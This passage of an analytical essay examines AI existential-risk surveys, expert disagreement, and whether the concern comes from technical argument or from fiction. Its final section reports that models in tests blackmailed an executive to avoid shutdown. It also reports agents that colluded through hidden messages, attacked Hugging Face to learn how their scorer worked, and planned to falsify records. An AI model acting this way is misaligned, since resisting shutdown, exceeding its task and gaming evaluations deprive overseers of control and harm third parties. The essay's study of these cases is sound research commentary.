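| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Experts, mostly not computer scientists | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

Some of these percentages are probabilities and others are shares of people, so their average would be meaningless. Even the probabilities describe different events. A researcher might give a 3% chance to AI killing everyone and a further 7% to AI permanently disempowering humanity. She might also think an AI accident that kills 50 people is more likely than not, and worry most about misinformation. She would answer 3% in the tournament, 10% in ESPAI and more than 50% to the forecasting panel's question about smaller disasters. The UCL survey would not count her as worried about existential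 risk. Her four answers would be consistent, but a careless reader could think they came from people who disagree.

Small samples are another problem. The news site Cybernews polled only 103 researchers in October 2026. Even if that sample were random, its percentages could be off by almost ten points in either direction by chance alone.

### How much depends on who answers

We can best judge how much results depend on who is surveyed when several groups answer the same question at the same time. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the highest group mean was four times the lowest. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The summit's median was two and a half times ESPAI's, on a roughly comparable question. The gap between the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and the researchers in ESPAI was similar,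 at about threefold.

So an estimate for this century can change several times over depending on who is surveyed. It can change even more depending on which outcome they are asked about. The forecasting panel's experts gave a 62% chance to a disaster by 2050 that might kill 50 people. They gave a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the pace of progress, to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. The first estimate is 12 to 62 times the second.

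Across the surveys, superforecasters give the lowest probability of extinction, at less than 1%. AI specialists give extinction or something similar a few per cent to 10%, and people who work on existential risk give the highest figure, around 25%. The specialists' answers are fairly stable over time. The technical groups in 2012–13 had means of 6% and 8%, the tournament's AI experts had a median of 3%, and ESPAI's medians have been 5% or 10%. When asked what concerns them most, researchers rank misinformation and misuse above extinction. These results support the claim that concern extends well beyond a few activists, but undermine any claim that researchers typically expect AI to destroy humanity.

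But a person's group doesn't predict their estimate well. Most of the tournament's 29 AI experts gave answers spread between one in a thousand and near certainty, and the summit attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

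## Do the concerns rest on technical analysis or on cultural narratives?

A probability doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Two researchers can both answer 10%, one after years of studying the argument and the other after watching *The Terminator*. The few surveys that cover researchers' reasons suggest that many AI researchers accept parts of the technical argument when someone presents it to them, but that most didn't get their probabilities by working through it.

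### What 111 experts knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated whether experts who dismiss the risk know the case for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and some personal contacts. About 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey and where Field was a fellow.

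The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, which overstates the experts' unfamiliarity with the term. The experts also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning, with 43% knowing little or nothing of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook idea of training a system to make as few errors as possible on its examples.

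Respondents also rated nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table shows five of the statements, with each group's average rating on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
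| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sorts the opinions into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always switch a bad system off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and wanted researchers to worry. Many people held a mixture of these opinions. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% (78% in the abstract) wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they thought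 a real danger had received too much publicity.

### Does knowing the argument make people worry?

The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some sceptics don't know the literature, and suggests that cartoonish public portrayals of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, may have put them off.

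Causation could also run the other way, because a worried person has a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its terms. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that in their ESPAI survey, people who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines may have done so because they were already concerned.

The terms may instead mainly show which community someone belongs to. "Instrumental convergence" and "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser, come from a fairly small circle of writers. People who join that circle could absorb its vocabulary and opinions together, in which case the two would be correlated even if the arguments had persuaded nobody.

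Around ten safety researchers could account for most of the weak correlation (−0.23) that Field found between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and rated the "overstated" claim at 1.57, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. Suppose that they also scored two points higher than the others on the five-point familiarity scale, and that among the others familiarity had no connection with opinion. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 on its own. Field could check this by repeating the calculation without the safety researchers.

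Knowing the term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. Most respondents had barely heard of instrumental convergence, yet half expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what it predicts. The safety researchers and the academics seem to disagree more about whether people could stop advanced AI than about whether it would develop such drives. They differed by less than half a point on the self-preservation statement, but by more than one and a half points on whether people could always switch AI off.

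To test whether arguments change minds, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages. These were a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed after any of them, so apparently neither a dramatic scenario nor a sober argument persuaded the experts. However, only 87 people continued past the passages, about 22 for each, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

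Respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing. One dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Several of the researchers interviewed about their reading had also rejected the film version.

### How far researchers follow the argument

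In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues showed some respondents Russell's plain-language statement of the alignment problem, which says that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not, on the whole, think it more valuable to work on today.

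Russell's argument is much like Wiener's 1960 argument about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and neither relies on a story. Most of these researchers found Russell's argument important, so the worry doesn't need a film to make it plausible. However, they had just read a summary of the argument, and people easily agree that a problem matters when someone presents it to them. A person can also accept Russell's point and expect nothing worse than faulty products.

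In the same survey, Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each one. Most respondents (82%) considered it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Researchers are thus most doubtful about the step that Thorstad disputes, from badly specified goals to the pursuit of power. If they had taken their views from films, we might expect the opposite pattern, because films often show machines seizing power and seldom show them misinterpreting a scoring rule.

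These results describe how researchers react to the argument, which may have little to do with how they arrived at their probabilities. People who had barely considered the subject gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents in general. This is good evidence that neither activists nor careful analysis explains the median. If researchers had reached 5% by weighing goals, capabilities and safeguards, those who hadn't done so should have given a different figure, unless by coincidence.

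People who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. Analysis could explain the difference, but so could earlier worry or having worried colleagues. One table in the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the people who had thought most giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought least. Another table shows a median of 5% for both groups on that question, so the two tables can't both be right.

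Popular culture is therefore most plausible as an explanation for the estimates of researchers who have never thought about the matter. Their 5% could have come from films, news reports, colleagues' remarks or the habit of choosing a small round number for anything unlikely. If films did influence them, they were only slightly persuaded, since most stories about rebellious machines present the rebellion as certain and their estimate is only 5%.

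### Eight weeks of structured debate

If people disagreed about AI risk only because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, a long, serious discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes such a discussion between eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts.

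The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of what followed.

| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
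| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI that beats humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants who changed their estimates didn't credit the arguments they had heard for the change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's earlier tournament ended the same way after four months of discussion. This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on a study with an intellectual opponent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

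The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming and could eventually do great harm. They disagreed mainly about how fast. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts pointed out that many of a continent's large mammals died out when humans arrived. Both views are broad pictures of how the world works, drawn from history rather than science fiction, and no calculation can settle which of them fits AI. If such pictures count as cultural narratives, both sides rely on one.

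The worried experts were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Careful people can reach very different estimates from such arguments, even when none of them is certain about any step. If a catastrophe requires five events, each made possible by the one before, someone who gives each step a 75% chance gets 24% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 25% gets 0.1%. Those totals are almost exactly the two groups' initial medians.

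A reader of the institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past contains no example. Another reader agreed but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. This reader added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe the argument, since it would make them some of the most important people in history if it were correct.

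The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. A highly informative one for both groups was whether their own peers changed theirs. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but it makes part of a person's estimate depend on who their colleagues are. Another informative event was whether METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theory but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Even so, the institute expected one of the best of these questions to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

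### An evening at Harvard

People new to the subject are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

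Participants' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the fifteen who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

So hearing the arguments can cause concern, at least briefly. But before the talk, people who knew a great deal gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew little, which is odd if knowledge steadily increases worry. The most likely reason is that a talk based on a book with that title attracts worried people, whatever they know. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Some in the audience may also have felt they should report more alarm after listening to Soares.

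The experts in Field's survey and the debaters in the institute's project hardly changed their views, while the Harvard newcomers did. If people form a view early and then keep it, the first account they meet may influence them more than later, better ones. For many future AI researchers, that first account is a novel or a film. This is a plausible mechanism for the science-fiction objection, but no study has followed people for long enough to test it.

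### The demand for a mechanism

Critics' stronger argument is that the warnings leave out how the killing would happen, not that they resemble films. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

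The report examined several proposed methods and found obstacles to each. An AI might design a lethal virus, but Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that making one is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already public, and that laws and controls on supplies have prevented most people from making them. An AI might seize nuclear weapons, but Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet.

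Soares considers such details beside the point. He worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it can start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons by methods people can't imagine. Xing calls this handwaving. If the answer to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no fact about laboratories or missile silos can count against the claim. The AI then resembles a genie with whatever powers the story needs, which would be a fault in the argument whether or not science fiction had influenced it.

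A chess analogy partly defends the prediction that a superintelligent machine would defeat humans, even if nobody can say how. A beginner playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner has a record of the champion's games, and both players must obey the same rules. Nobody has a record of superintelligent machines at work, and intelligence doesn't speed up some physical processes, such as the growth of a virus culture.

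Critics call vague warnings about AI untestable and specific ones science fiction. *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write, gives critics details to check, but those details also make the exact sequence of events less probable and the text more like a novel.

Khlaaf's test is hard to apply to any rare disaster. Suppose we think the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50% to about 47%. The same would be true of estimates for nuclear war. But the steps leading to the disaster can be tested separately, and people should become less worried if the predictions about those steps fail. The worried experts among the Forecasting Research Institute's debaters accepted this. They said they would be less worried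 if years of further progress produced no systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) makes a similar demand about self-improvement. He argues that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain how a machine that optimises a goal people gave it could keep inventing new concepts at an ever faster pace. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, and compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but haven't got them to sustain one another.

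This is a serious challenge to forecasts of runaway progress. It is a weaker objection to concerns about losing control, which depend on systems being able to outmanoeuvre the people in charge of them, whoever designed those systems. The comparison with cells is also only an analogy, since engineers have built many machines without first solving the equivalent problem in biology.

Klainerman also says that the "true origin" of the extinction warning is a 1983 essay by Vinge. But Turing, Wiener and Good had all published warnings or speculations about such machines by 1965, and Klainerman quotes Good's paper a few pages later. He could drop the history without weakening his argument, because his objection that the warning lacks a mechanism doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

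Critics also say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that is happening now. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow damage to society, such as fake news and inequality. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that AI can worsen the danger of nuclear war but that the real danger is still the weapons. These claims about priorities could be correct even if the mechanism were sound and the extinction risk were 5%. Settling them would take evidence that worry about one kind of harm reduces work on the other. Field's respondents didn't seem to think safety work conflicts with progress in general, since only 17% thought that it often slows progress and wastes time.

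### Indifferent machines and embarrassed scientists

Defenders of the warnings usually begin by saying that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. They also say that critics have the wrong story in mind. The machines in popular films hate people or want revenge, whereas Soares describes systems that "don't care about us" and would make the world unsurvivable for people in pursuit of another goal.

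This difference is real, and it answers the objection that the argument requires conscious or malicious machines. It doesn't answer Khlaaf or Xing, because an indifferent machine would need as much physical power to kill everyone as a hateful one, and changing the motive doesn't explain how a machine could do it.

The resemblance to fiction may also have discouraged some researchers from voicing concerns. In ESPAI, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. The question didn't specify whose concerns, so respondents may have been thinking of the public. Still, a researcher who knows that colleagues think this way has a reason not to raise the subject with them. The effect should be strongest in public statements and weakest in anonymous surveys such as ESPAI. If so, anyone who judges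 the field's opinion by researchers' public statements will underestimate their concern.

Lin suggested that beliefs can come from the experience of programming rather than from reading. He said there is "something very seductive" about programming a computer and having it spring to life, and that people who have felt this may come to expect limitless progress. This plausibly explains the views of some enthusiasts and some pessimists, but he offered no evidence, and it could apply equally to programmers who aren't worried.

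### What AI agents have done

Since 2025 the argument has been able to draw on experiments as well as theory and fiction. In Anthropic's tests, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Both instrumental convergence and the theory that models copy the computers in stories predict this behavior.

Changing the test can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that blackmails people because it serves a goal should stop when blackmail no longer helps, whereas a model that is imitating a story should respond to how closely the scene resembles one. Anthropic's finding that a model misbehaved more often under an unfamiliar name favours imitation, because a new name doesn't change which actions serve the goal. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might learn from stories that threatened characters look for leverage, then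 do the same when it serves its goal. The tests therefore show that current models can choose harmful means, but they are weak evidence that any capable system would do so regardless of its training data.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to explain as imitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days they spent at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

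METR (2026) published the investigators' finding that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave a different motive, repeating OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

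Much of the evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote while reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But the agents' actions also fit this motive. Stealing solutions would have gained them little, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no solutions. The attack also tapered off after it found nothing useful about the scorer, although many of the agents had finished running by then.

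The agents sought information, access and allies, all for the narrow goal of a passing score. That motive is close to what the technical argument predicts and far from the motives AI has in most films. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators on Planned Obsolescence, offered the simple explanation that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful to a system that is trying very hard to finish its task. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify their records aimed to fool the scoring program, not the people running the test.

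Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Instrumental convergence can allow for this, because it treats survival only as a means, but it doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own score to help others. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and some agents believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances.

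Stories may still have played a part. One agent that discovered the messages reacted with "OH MY GOD!", which it must have learned from human writing. But science fiction rarely deals with scoring programs. Training that rewards a model for high scores would be a more direct source of this behaviour, though the investigators' findings on motive don't establish where the behaviour came from.

The attack also bears on Thorstad's objection that an agent can want something without being ruthless about it. During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then using the message board joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The ability to give sound moral reasons, which had reassured Thorstad when he questioned GPT-4o, didn't restrain them. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority,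 and they were taking a test that asked them to hack things. They wanted a better score, which didn't require them to disempower anyone.

For a sceptic who asked in 2023 for demonstrations instead of theory, this event demonstrates the early steps of the argument, in which agents pursue a stand-in for what their developers wanted and use drastic means to reach it. It doesn't show that such agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them, or answer Xing's questions about laboratories and supply chains. It also can't explain why researchers were worried before it happened.

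METR now wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. A useful experiment would be to repeat the exercise in a sealed simulation and tell the agents truthfully that the scorer ignores how they got their answers. Agents that wanted a passing score would then have no reason to attack anyone, but agents acting out a story about machines that band together might still attack.
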